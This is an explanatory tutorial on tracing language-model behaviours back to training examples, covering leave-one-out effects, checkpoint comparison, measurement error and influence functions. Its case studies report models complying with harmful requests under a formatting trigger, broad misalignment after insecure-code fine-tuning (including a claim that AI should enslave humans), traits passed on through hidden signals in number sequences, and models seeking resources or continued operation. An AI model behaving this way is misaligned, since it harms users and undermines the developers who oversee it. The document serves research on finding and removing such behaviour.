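# Tracing a model's hidden behaviour back to the training examples responsible

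## What makes a training example responsible for a behaviour

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example, or group of examples, contributed to something a trained model does. A language model learns its behaviour from far more text than anyone could read, and some of that behaviour surprises its developers. They can use attribution to trace the surprising behaviour back to the training text.

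Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found one such surprise in OLMo 2, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The model refuses harmful requests on their own, but complies about 7% of the time when the user adds a harmless formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. Nobody intended this, and standard safety tests miss it because they don't include such instructions. A copy of the model saved one training stage earlier almost never complies, with or without the instruction, so the cause is probably among the 378,341 examples used in between. Finding the responsible examples requires knowing what an example is at that stage and what it would mean for one to be responsible.

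### What training does with an example

A language model uses a large set of numbers, its parameters, to turn a text into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). To adjust the parameters during training, the training program computes a loss for each example, a number that measures how badly the model did. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which gives how fast the loss would rise if each parameter grew slightly. The program uses the gradient to move the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, usually after averaging the gradients over a batch of examples. An example affects the model only through its gradient when it is used, and the same example would change the parameters differently earlier or later in training.

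A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's parameters from some point in training. An example's gradient shows which way the example pushes those parameters. A layer is one of the successive steps in the model's computation, and an activation is the vector of numbers that a layer produces for a given input. Activations show how the model represents a text.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of OLMo 2's training, which makes the model a convenient example. Pretraining takes at least 90% of the computation. Each training example in this stage is a stretch of a document, such as a web page, an academic paper or a file of code, and the model learns to predict each next token. OLMo 2's pretraining set holds about 3.9 trillion tokens in 3.08 billion documents, with over 95% from the web. Mid-training takes the remaining 5–10% of the computation. It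 keeps the same task but uses a smaller selection of better web pages, reference works and synthetic mathematics, while the size of the training steps shrinks to zero. Walsh and colleagues ran mid-training three times on the seven-billion-parameter version, with the data in a different order each time, and averaged the three results, so no single sequence of examples produced the averaged model.

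Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), an example is a prompt with a response to imitate. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it is a prompt with an accepted response and a rejected one, and training makes the model favour the accepted response. The 378,341 candidate examples in the OLMo 2 case are of this second kind. For each prompt, the developers sampled responses from a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o, which was also in the pool, grade them. They used the highest-scoring response as the accepted one and picked the rejected one at random from the rest. The last stage is reinforcement learning, where the fixed part of an example is only a prompt and a way of checking the answer, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution. The model writes the responses itself and receives a reward when they pass the check,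 so part of the training data is created during training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes much the same process for the successor model, with a stage for long documents added at the end of base training.

Some bad examples are easy to recognise on inspection, such as a preference pair whose accepted response complies with a harmful request. It is harder to recognise the examples behind emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no comment. On a set of selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, including the claim that AI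 should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50%. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent in the examples, more than their content, produces the change. If so, an investigator could read all 6,000 answers without finding a sentence that matches what the model later says.

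### Responsibility as a counterfactual

Attribution therefore defines responsibility by a comparison: what would the model do if its developers had trained it without the example? Let $D$ be the training set and $\theta(D)$ the parameters that training on $D$ produces. Let $f$ be the target function, the number computed from the model that stands for the behaviour, for instance the share of harmful prompts with a formatting instruction that the model answers. The leave-one-out effect of an example $z$ is

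$$\Delta(z) = f(\theta(D)) - f(\theta(D \setminus \{z\})),$$

where $D \setminus \{z\}$ is the training set with $z$ taken out. If the model answers 7 such prompts in 100, and a model retrained without $z$ answers 6, then $\Delta(z)$ is one percentage point. A negative value means that the example held the behaviour back. The leave-group-out effect of a set of examples $S$ has the same form:

$$\Delta(S) = f(\theta(D)) - f(\theta(D \setminus S)).$$

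The effect of a group of examples may not equal the sum of their individual effects, because examples can substitute for or depend on one another. Many practical methods still add up individual scores, and *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) identifies overcounting of near-duplicates as one consequence.

The notation hides the role of chance. Training starts from random parameters and takes its examples in random order, so two runs on identical data give different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats $\theta(D)$ as a random draw. Researchers usually handle this by comparing the average over many runs with the example to the average over many runs without it. Averages can mislead too. In a small regression task, the same paper found an example whose removal moved the average prediction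 only modestly but sharply widened the spread between runs. A developer releases a single model, so an example that makes a harmful behaviour vary more between runs may matter as much as one that makes it more frequent. Even the average takes many training runs to measure. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 runs to obtain leave-one-out effects for just 50 examples on GPT2-small, a very small model by present standards.

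Removing examples shortens the training run unless something replaces them. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) used replacement in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, which gives an unusually clean measurement of a single document's effect. They repeated the official mid-training stage of the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 from the same starting checkpoint, with the same data in the same order, except that they swapped chosen documents into about 0.2% of the positions. They compared the result with the Allen Institute's own model, which was trained without those documents. The documents came in matched pairs, and a coin flip decided which one of each pair went in.

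Across 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, one exposure raised a document's log-probability by an average of 0.0221 per token relative to its partner, making each token about 2% more probable. The effect varied so much between documents that it rarely identified an individual one. Banaei and colleagues' prespecified test, which used one threshold for all kinds of document, detected 3.8% of the inserted documents at a false-positive rate of 1%. Papers in physics, mathematics and similar fields from the arXiv repository gained 0.0421 per token even when they were not inserted, evidently because related papers were. This was more than the 0.0232 per token that an inserted arXiv paper gained over its partner. These results concern the document's own text, where an example's effect should be easiest to see. A single document's effect on a distant behaviour is probably even smaller, though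 results from a one-billion-parameter model and one stage of training cannot settle that.

In reinforcement learning, removing a prompt early on changes the model's responses to later prompts, and so changes the rest of its training data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) counts this change as part of the effect of removing the prompt. The paper also draws a general rule from earlier work, which is to keep the quantity one wants separate from the method that approximates it. Most scoring methods estimate, without retraining, how $f$ would respond to a change in an example's weight, and the resulting influence score can estimate one counterfactual well and another poorly.

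$\Delta$ is the right quantity for deciding which data to delete before the next run, because that is a question about retraining. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) argues, however, that retraining is not the only ground truth for explaining one particular trained model. This objection has some force, since a retrained model also differs from the released one by chance. *GUDA* (2026), a study of image generators, similarly calls its comparison of models with and without a group "operational" and not a causal claim about an individual case.

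### Necessary, sufficient, contributing or merely similar

In ordinary speech, "responsible" covers several claims that need different evidence. A group of examples is necessary if the behaviour disappears when the group is left out of training. It is sufficient if adding it to the training data produces the behaviour in a model that would not otherwise have it. It contributes if leaving it out reduces $f$ by any amount. Examples may also be called responsible merely because they resemble the output, whether or not training on them affected the behaviour.

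The 6,000 insecure-code examples were sufficient for emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. They were also necessary in that run, since the model without them gave no misaligned answers. It does not follow that any single example was sufficient or necessary. Sufficiency also depends on the model. Betley and colleagues found the effect nearly absent in weaker models, so what GPT-4o had learned in pretraining was part of the cause. If two near-copies each suffice for a behaviour, neither is necessary, and the leave-one-out effect of each is about zero. For a single document among billions, researchers can usually hope to show only that it contributed to the behaviour.

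Resemblance is the meaning of "responsible" most easily mistaken for the others, because text searches find it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard terms for this distinction. A corroborative attribution points to a source that supports the output by containing the same words, paraphrasing them or logically implying them. It doesn't depend on how the model produced the output, so the source need not be in the training data, and a different model that gave the same answer would get the same corroborating sources. A contributive attribution points to a training source and compares the model with one trained without that source.

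Worledge and colleagues distinguish two ways of making this second comparison, by the loss on the output or by whether the output still means the same thing. In their example, a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. If the model would say "At least 3,000 kilometers" without a certain source, the original claim no longer follows from the new answer, so the source counts as contributive when meaning is compared. If the new answer were "3,475,000 meters", the source would not count, although the loss might well have changed.

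Training data can corroborate a behaviour without contributing to it, or contribute without corroborating it. *Watch the Weights* (2025) used a language model to sort 3,000 examples from an OLMo model's fine-tuning data by topic, and between 1.7% and 3.7% of them were political. The paper's method, which searches the changes in a model's parameters for directions tied to particular topics, found none for politics. The method can miss such directions, so this result is only suggestive. There is stronger evidence that data can contribute without corroborating. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the experimenters fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code until it was misaligned, had it generate sequences of numbers, and removed every sequence that contained a number with sinister associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still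 make a model misaligned, even though a search for texts resembling the harmful answers would have missed those sequences.

### The assumption that the set is small

Most attribution work also assumes that one can trace specific behaviours of a model to a specific set of training examples. Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024) call this the "data attribution hypothesis" in *LMD3*, and point out that it tacitly requires the set to be small relative to the whole corpus. If half the corpus contributes a little to a behaviour, one can still rank the examples, but those at the top explain hardly any of the behaviour.

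Some behaviours may not have a small set of training examples behind them. A small set is plausible for a rare fact that appears in a handful of documents, but much less so for fluency or tone, and most of the behaviours that worry developers fall between these. Even in the OLMo 2 case, Xiao and Aranguri's largest interventions changed 30,000 preference pairs, about 8% of the set. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measure how densely the training texts cluster around a test question, which doesn't require assuming that a small set is responsible. When they mixed paraphrases of test questions into fine-tuning data, accuracy on those questions rose, and density predicted the rise. The pretraining results were less clear. Texts with closer neighbours in the corpus were slightly easier for the model to predict, but the correlation reversed when density was estimated from a random sample of the corpus.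 These results are consistent with some behaviours depending on very many examples, each with little effect, so investigators have to find out whether a given behaviour has a small set behind it.

### What an investigator needs, and who has it

Computing $\Delta$, or checking an estimate of it, requires the training data, the training code, intermediate checkpoints and the means to retrain. The data should include the order in which the model saw it. Banaei and colleagues could build their comparison because a published random seed fixes OLMo 2's data order and the released checkpoint included the optimizer state, the running record of past gradients that the training program uses to compute each update. Comparing checkpoints shows between which stages of training a behaviour appeared, and retraining can start from the last checkpoint before it appeared.

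The second purpose determines what an investigator can afford. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that developing their 32-billion-parameter thinking model took about 56 days on 1,024 high-end graphics processors, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. About 47 of those days went to the base model and about 9 to post-training, where they ran each stage several times to tune its settings. An investigator who suspects the preference data can restart from the SFT checkpoint and repeat a small part of the run, but one who suspects a document from early pretraining has to pay for most of it. At that price, nobody will ever measure the leave-one-out effect of each of three billion documents.

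A model's developer normally has the data, code, checkpoints and computing power, but outsiders rarely do. Developers of most models described as open source release only the weights (the parameters) and keep the datasets and training process private, as The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* notes. Ettinger and colleagues reserve "fully open" for releases that include data from intermediate stages of training, and name Marin and Apertus beside their own. Xiao and Aranguri apply a stricter standard. They worked on OLMo 2 because they judged it the only recent, competitive family to release its post-training data, training framework and intermediate checkpoints. A company that fine-tunes someone else's proprietary model through an online service has partial access. It has its own fine-tuning examples and can repeat the run without some of them, but it usually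 cannot compute gradients or read activations, and it cannot access the pretraining data.

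## Stating the behaviour precisely and finding the training stage it came from

Every attribution score depends on the target function $f$, so an investigator has to define the behaviour before scoring any example. Usually they have only an anecdote to start from. In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar in conversation. A safety researcher at OpenAI had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in its answers and asked colleagues to include those words in a check of its verbal habits. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. Counting words worked because the habit had its own vocabulary, although when the staff looked for other creatures, most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Most behaviours that worry developers, including compliance with harmful requests,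 have no such vocabulary.

### Prompts, samples and a judge

For these behaviours, the investigator collects prompts that bring the behaviour out and matches them with prompts that lack only the suspected trigger. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, used this design on model organisms, models that researchers deliberately train to show a behaviour in order to study it. One of their models had learned to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman. They measured how often it chose that diagnosis in cases with and without the trigger. If both rates had been high, the model would have learned to give that diagnosis to everyone.

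Xiao and Aranguri compared two checkpoints on two kinds of prompt, giving four conditions. They had a language model write 8,000 harmful requests and kept 150 that produced harmful responses only from the DPO model with a formatting instruction. These prompts are useful for characterising the behaviour but not for estimating its frequency, because they were selected for producing it. Xiao and Aranguri measured the rate on 120 other prompts, taken from real users' conversations, and sampled 100 responses to each.

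An LLM judge, a language model instructed to rate responses against a written rubric, then scored each response from 0 to 100 for harmfulness, and scores above 50 counted as harmful. To check the judge, a person labelled 250 responses that it had classified as harmful and 250 that it had classified as clean. The person's labels matched the judge's on 90.6% of them. When a behaviour is rare, that level of agreement still leaves its rate uncertain. The judge's scores gave a rate of 7%. Suppose the labelled responses were typical and the disagreements were split evenly between the two groups. The person would then consider about 9% of the "clean" responses harmful, and because clean responses make up 93% of the total, the person's own rate would be about 15%. If every disagreement were a false alarm by the judge, the person's rate would be under 6%. Investigators should therefore report agreement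 separately for the two groups. Comparing models with the same judge removes some of the error, because false alarms largely cancel in the difference if they are equally common in both models.

### The uncertainty of a 7% rate

How precise is a rate of 7% measured on $n = 120$ prompts with $K = 100$ responses each? If all 12,000 responses were independent, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{nK}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.07 \times 0.93}{12{,}000}} \approx 0.0023,$$

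and the 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, would be 7% ± 0.46 percentage points. But some requests tempt the model more than others, and a hundred responses to one request provide much less information than single responses to a hundred requests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of variation. Let $V$ be the variance of the true rates between prompts, and $W$ the average variance of single responses to the same prompt. The standard error is then

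$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(V + \frac{W}{K}\right)}.$$

For yes-or-no scores, $V + W = p(1-p)$, which is 0.0651 here. If the prompts' true rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, $V$ is 0.01 and $W$ is 0.0551. The standard error is then 0.0094, which makes the interval four times as wide as before.

| Prompts | Responses to each | Differences between prompts | 95% interval around 7% |
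|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 100 | None | ± 0.46 points |
| 120 | 100 | Standard deviation of 10 points | ± 1.84 points |
| 120 | 100 | Each prompt always or never succeeds | ± 4.57 points |
| 1,200 | 10 | Standard deviation of 10 points | ± 0.70 points |

The last row uses the same 12,000 responses as the others, so it is usually better to write more prompts before sampling more responses. In practice, the investigator can avoid guessing $V$ by calculating the 120 observed rates, one per prompt, and dividing their standard deviation by $\sqrt{120}$.

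Xiao and Aranguri report a rate of 7.63% ± 0.36. They describe the interval as a bootstrap over prompts, which means redrawing the prompts at random many times and recalculating the rate each time. But the interval would be ± 0.48 even if all the responses were independent, and differences between prompts can only widen it. An interval of ± 0.36 would make sense if the 120 prompts were treated as fixed. It would then cover the model's behaviour on those prompts, but not on harmful requests of that kind in general.

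Miller also recommends comparing checkpoints by subtracting their scores prompt by prompt, since prompts that tend to elicit the behaviour from one checkpoint usually do so from the other. If the two sets of scores have equal spreads and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference. Another of Miller's recommendations is to leave the sampling temperature, which controls how random the responses are, where users have it. At zero, the model always chooses its most likely token, so a behaviour that appears in 7% of responses could vanish from the test while still occurring in use.

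### Continuous measures

A rate also misses changes in very rare behaviour. If training raises the chance of a harmful answer a hundredfold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, a hundred samples will most likely contain no such answer before or after training. But the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, rise from −11.5 to −6.9.

To measure such changes without waiting for the answer to appear, the investigator can supply it. For a prompt $x$ and a chosen response $y$, the model assigns a probability to each token of $y$ given what comes before, and the sum of their logarithms is the log-probability $\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$. A common target compares a compliant response $y_i^+$ with a refusal $y_i^-$ on each of $n$ prompts:

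$$f(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log p_\theta(y_i^+ \mid x_i) - \log p_\theta(y_i^- \mid x_i)\right].$$

This quantity involves no sampling, which removes $W$, and it changes smoothly with the parameters, as gradient-based scoring requires. Unlike a yes-or-no rate, it can also show changes as small as the 2% per token that Banaei and colleagues measured after a single exposure to a document.

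The drawback is that $f$ now depends on particular wordings. A model can become more compliant but use different words, so that $y^+$ is no more likely than before. It can also come to favour the style of $y^+$ without complying more often. Using several responses per prompt reduces the problem. It is also worth checking that $f$ rises and falls with the judged rate across checkpoints before relying on it.

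### Targets that measure the wrong thing

Sampling more responses to a single prompt does not average out the variation between prompts. If $V$ is 0.01, the standard error stays at 10 points or more regardless of the number of responses. A scoring method given only one prompt may also favour examples that share the prompt's subject over examples of the behaviour. One of Xiao and Aranguri's prompts is a request for something harmful to say when yelling at one's parents, and a method given only that prompt may rank examples about family arguments above examples of compliance.

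A target can also use the wrong context. OpenAI found that goblin mentions were concentrated in ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which adds instructions to be playful before the conversation begins. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as everywhere else. Measuring the target only on ordinary conversations would have shown a much weaker habit and no sign that training for the personality was involved.

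Broad descriptions cause a different problem, because they can mix the behaviour of interest with others. In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Rosser and Lee studied general habits of an OLMo 3 model, such as presenting both sides of a question or leaning liberal. Under their first instructions, the judge gave the earlier, mid-trained model low marks when it wandered off the question. Part of the measured difference therefore came from the later model staying on task, so they rewrote the instructions. A label such as "misaligned" has a similar weakness, because it can combine behaviours that came from different data. Tracing dangerous advice and hostility to humans separately, for example, would show whether they have the same origin.

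### Running the same test on successive checkpoints

Once the behaviour is defined, the investigator runs the same prompts, sampling settings and judge on each saved checkpoint and looks for the stage where the behaviour's score changes. For harmful compliance in OLMo 2, that stage was DPO. Harmful compliance rose gradually across checkpoints within DPO, which suggests that many examples contributed rather than a single bad batch, though Xiao and Aranguri tested these checkpoints on only ten prompts.

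Comparing a model only at the start and end of training can miss a behaviour that rises and then falls. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tested OLMo 3 at several stages of training on 76 tasks that give a model the chance to seek means useful for almost any goal, such as resources or continued operation. The model did so on 25% of tasks after SFT, 38% after DPO and 46% after 200 steps of reinforcement learning. By the end of reinforcement learning, the share had fallen below its SFT level, so comparing only the SFT and final models would have suggested that nothing after SFT encouraged the behaviour. Totals can also hide changes on individual tasks. Between SFT and DPO, the model began showing the behaviour on 18 tasks and stopped on 8, for a net rise of 10.

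A change at one stage also does not prove that the stage's data would have the same effect elsewhere. Each stage starts from the model the last one produced, so a single sequence of checkpoints cannot separate a stage's own effect from what it inherited. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this by training models along five paths, including SFT alone and SFT followed by DPO, by reinforcement learning, or by both in either order. Without such experiments, comparing public checkpoints provides only observational evidence. Later stages can also strengthen or weaken behaviour learned earlier. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) followed habits learned in SFT through the later stages of Tülu 3, another Allen Institute model family, and found that they sometimes grew and sometimes shrank, in a direction that could not be predicted in advance, but generally did not disappear.

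A behaviour may originate in another model's training. OpenAI traced its models' mentions of goblins to a reward used in reinforcement learning for the Nerdy personality, but GPT-5.5, which never launched with that personality, mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5's SFT data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", which OpenAI attributes to reusing model-written answers from earlier training. An investigator with only GPT-5.5's checkpoints could have found those examples, but not the reward that led to them.

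### Did the stage teach the behaviour or bring it out?

A training stage can make a behaviour more frequent by teaching the model something new or by making it more likely to do what it could already do. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that SFT and reinforcement learning can each do either. If the stage only made an existing behaviour more likely, the examples that taught it are in earlier data, and many unrelated examples in the current stage may have been enough to bring it out.

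The difficulty is greatest when the earlier checkpoint barely functions as an assistant. Rosser and Lee compared OLMo 3's mid-trained model with an SFT version that they trained on about 1% of the official data. The mid-trained model gave a usable assistant answer 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% for the SFT version. Any habit found in all usable answers would become more than three times as common, even if SFT did not train that habit specifically.

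Three tests separate the two effects. The first starts the earlier model's reasoning with "Okay, ", a common opening in that model's own reasoning, to see whether a small push towards answering is enough. The second compares only usable answers from both models. The third takes a response in which the official SFT model showed the behaviour, cuts it off just before the behaviour appears, and has both models continue. If the earlier model then shows the same behaviour, it already had the tendency and mainly needed to reach a point where it applied.

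The first two tests narrowed the gap for every behaviour and closed it for some. Large gaps remained for bold formatting, refusing harmful requests and telling users that their feelings are valid. The tests can disagree, since only refusal and validating feelings looked newly taught on the third. Each also has a weakness, because selecting usable answers may leave only the questions that were easiest for the earlier model, and a long borrowed opening may supply the behaviour's tone as well as its setting. Rosser and Lee treat the distinction as a hypothesis that needs more work, though it fits their finding that removing suspected examples seldom changed these behaviours.

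When success is easy to check, the investigator can instead give the earlier model many attempts. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) compared a Tülu model before and after 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on competition mathematics. The later model did better with 16 attempts per problem, but the earlier one did better with 256, which suggests that training had concentrated the model on solutions it could already find. Some successes in 256 attempts may be lucky guesses, but that is true of both models.

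### Traces left by narrow fine-tuning

Comparing the checkpoints' activations can sometimes reveal what a stage's data was about, without access to that data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) fed 10,000 unrelated web texts to models before and after fine-tuning. They averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five token positions. They then translated these averages into words, and also added them to the fine-tuned model's activations as it generated text. One model had acquired a preference for cats by training only on sequences of numbers. Its difference translated into words such as "cat" and "kitty", and adding it turned a joke about a barista into one about cat coffee.

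The tests covered 33 model organisms built from seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. A GPT-5 agent that could see these results and send five prompts to the models identified the general subject of the training in 91% of cases. An agent limited to conversation identified it in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts. The trace appears to be a form of overfitting. When every training example shares a theme, the model can lower its loss by representing that theme all the time. Cancelling the trace made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Broad chat training left little or no trace of this kind.

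Most behaviours of practical concern arise in broad training, so a method that succeeds on a narrowly trained model may depend on a signal that broadly trained models lack. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing unrelated text into the training data. When they added an equal amount of it, their agents no longer identified the subject reliably, though some models also learned the planted facts less well. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found that mixing is an unreliable remedy. They trained small models in seven ways to show the same habits at similar rates. In eight comparisons using a model trained to describe another model's activations, mixing made the habit harder to identify in two, easier in two and about equally hard in four. The most realistic of the seven methods built the habits into OLMo 2's original DPO data, and these habits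 were usually among the hardest to identify.

Artificial models may sometimes make the task harder, however. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 published model organisms with DPO instead of SFT and found that where general ability recovered most, one tool for reading activations also became better at revealing the planted rule. The original, cruder training had apparently damaged the models in a way that hid the rule. These three studies tested tools for reading models, not attribution methods. The closest evidence on attribution comes from Rosser and Lee, whose methods worked well on bad financial advice deliberately mixed into harmless data but mostly failed on habits from ordinary SFT.

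## Scoring each example with gradients

Once $f$ is defined and the training stage is located, the investigator needs to estimate $\Delta(z)$ for every candidate example. For harmful compliance in OLMo 2, there are 378,341 candidate preference pairs, too many to repeat DPO once for each. Gradient methods estimate all of these effects from an existing model. They calculate how $f$ would change if an example's weight in the training loss changed very slightly, then extrapolate to the effect of removing the example.

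### The influence function

The calculation comes from the statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. It assumes that training has found the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise the average loss over the $N$ training examples, $J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i L(z_i, \theta)$. Now give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$. The best parameters become

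$$\theta^*(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; J(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z, \theta).$$

An extra weight of $1/N$ has the same effect as adding a second copy of $z$, and $-1/N$ has the same effect as removing it. At a minimum the gradient is zero:

$$\nabla J(\theta^*(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z, \theta^*(\varepsilon)) = 0.$$

This stays true as $\varepsilon$ changes, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to $\varepsilon$ is also zero. At $\varepsilon = 0$ that gives

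$$H \frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(z, \theta^*) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta^*).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$. It describes the curvature of the loss, or how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. The last step projects the movement of the parameters onto the gradient of the target function:

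$$I_f(z) = \nabla f(\theta^*)^\top \frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon} = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta^*), \qquad \Delta(z) \approx \frac{I_f(z)}{N}.$$

The factor $-\nabla L$ is the push that $z$ gives the parameters. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ converts this push into a change in the parameters. The same push moves them a long way where the loss is nearly flat, but only a little where it curves steeply, because there the other examples hold them in place. Multiplying by $\nabla f$ then gives the resulting change in the target function. A positive score means that more weight on $z$ would strengthen the behaviour. The derivation is the same for SFT, where $L$ measures how badly the model predicts a response, and for DPO, where $L$ is the loss on a preference pair.

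### A model with two parameters

Suppose a model predicts a number by adding $a$ if the input has feature A and $b$ if it has feature B, and its loss is half the squared error. Eight of its ten training examples have only feature A, with targets 2, 0 and six 1s, so training sets $a = 1$. The other two have only feature B, with targets 2 and 0, so training sets $b = 1$. The target function is the prediction for a new input with both features, $f = a + b = 2$. Which contributes more to $f$, the A example with target 2 or the B example with target 2?

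The model predicts 1 for both examples, so each has a gradient of −1 for its own parameter, which pushes that parameter upwards. $f$ depends equally on both parameters. Without the Hessian, the score would be the product of the two gradients, and the examples would tie. But eight of the ten examples constrain $a$ and only two constrain $b$, so the curvature is 0.8 along $a$ and 0.2 along $b$. Dividing by the curvature gives the B example four times the score.

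| | A example | B example |
|---|---|---|
| Product of gradients, without $H$ | 1 | 1 |
| Influence score $I_f$ | 1.25 | 5 |
| Estimated $\Delta$ (score divided by 10) | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Actual $\Delta$ after retraining | 0.143 | 1 |

Actually removing the A example leaves seven targets that average 6/7, so $f$ falls by 0.143. Without the B example, $b$ falls to 0 and $f$ falls by 1. The influence function ranks the two examples correctly but underestimates both effects, giving only half the true effect for the B example. It extrapolates linearly from a tiny change in an example's weight to its complete removal, which works when many other examples affect the same parameter but fails when few do. It may therefore underestimate single-example effects most for rare behaviours.

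### Approximating the Hessian

A model with $d$ parameters has a Hessian with $d^2$ entries, and inverting it takes on the order of $d^3$ operations, as *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) notes. For a model with seven billion parameters, the matrix would take up about 98 exabytes at two bytes per entry. The inverse also might not exist, because developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and the loss of a neural network is flat in many directions and can curve downwards in others.

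Most methods therefore replace $H$ with $G + \lambda I$. The Gauss–Newton matrix $G$ treats the model's outputs as if they changed linearly with the parameters. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains that this discards the part of the Hessian that can make curvature negative. The damping constant $\lambda$ adds a little curvature in every direction, so no direction is completely flat. Damping also changes the scores. In the two-parameter model, $\lambda = 0.2$ reduces them from 1.25 and 5 to 1 and 2.5, and a very large $\lambda$ brings back the tie.

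One can multiply a gradient by the inverse of $G + \lambda I$ without writing the matrix down. An older algorithm called LiSSA does this in repeated small steps, often thousands. Each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and the whole process must be repeated for every new target function. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made the calculation practical for language models with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

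EK-FAC first ignores any interaction between different layers, which leaves one block of curvature for each weight matrix. A matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its block still has 281 trillion entries. To shrink the block, EK-FAC uses the structure of the gradient. For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product of two vectors: the activation $a$ that enters the layer and the gradient $\delta$ of the loss with respect to the layer's output. For language models, $G$ is the average product of such gradients with themselves, computed on next tokens drawn from the model's own predictions. If $a$ and $\delta$ are independent, the average splits into two much smaller matrices:

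$$G_{\text{layer}} = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top \otimes \delta\delta^\top] \approx \mathbb{E}[aa^\top] \otimes \mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top] = A \otimes S.$$

The symbol $\otimes$ stands for the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. $A$ and $S$ together have 33.6 million entries instead of 281 trillion, and one can invert them separately. This much is the older K-FAC method. In practice $a$ and $\delta$ are not independent, so the curvatures that K-FAC implies can be wrong. EK-FAC keeps the directions $Q$ that come from the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$, but measures the average squared gradient along each direction again and puts these corrected curvatures into a diagonal matrix $\Lambda$. The inverse is then simple:

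$$(G + \lambda I)^{-1} \approx Q(\Lambda + \lambda I)^{-1}Q^\top.$$

An investigator fits $Q$ and $\Lambda$ once per model, multiplies the inverse by $\nabla f$ once per target function, and takes the product of the result with each candidate example's gradient. Computing the candidate gradients takes the most compute. Grosse and colleagues note that doing this for a whole pretraining corpus takes as much compute as pretraining. To reduce the work, they used each training gradient for dozens of target functions. For some targets, they also used a keyword search to choose 10,000 candidates, which can miss examples that are related in meaning but share few words with the output.

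### Why the score differs from retraining

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared influence scores with the results of leave-one-out retraining. The two agreed well for logistic regression, which has a single best solution, but poorly for neural networks. They divided the discrepancy into five parts. Two are true errors, which come from the straight-line extrapolation and the approximate inverse. In most of the networks they tested, these two were at least ten times smaller than the rest.

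The other three parts arise because the formula estimates something different from what retraining measures. The first comes from the starting point. Suppose we remove both B examples from the two-parameter model's training data, so that nothing in the data determines $b$. Retraining from $b = 0$ leaves $b$ at 0 and lowers $f$ by 1, whereas continuing from the trained model leaves $b$ at 1 and $f$ unchanged. The two examples have influence scores of 5 and −5, which add up to zero and so match the result of continuing from the trained model. The second part comes from damping, which penalises moving away from the current parameters. The third comes from unfinished training. If the model had not reached a minimum, training it further without $z$ would also improve its fit to the other examples, and that improvement has nothing to do with $z$.

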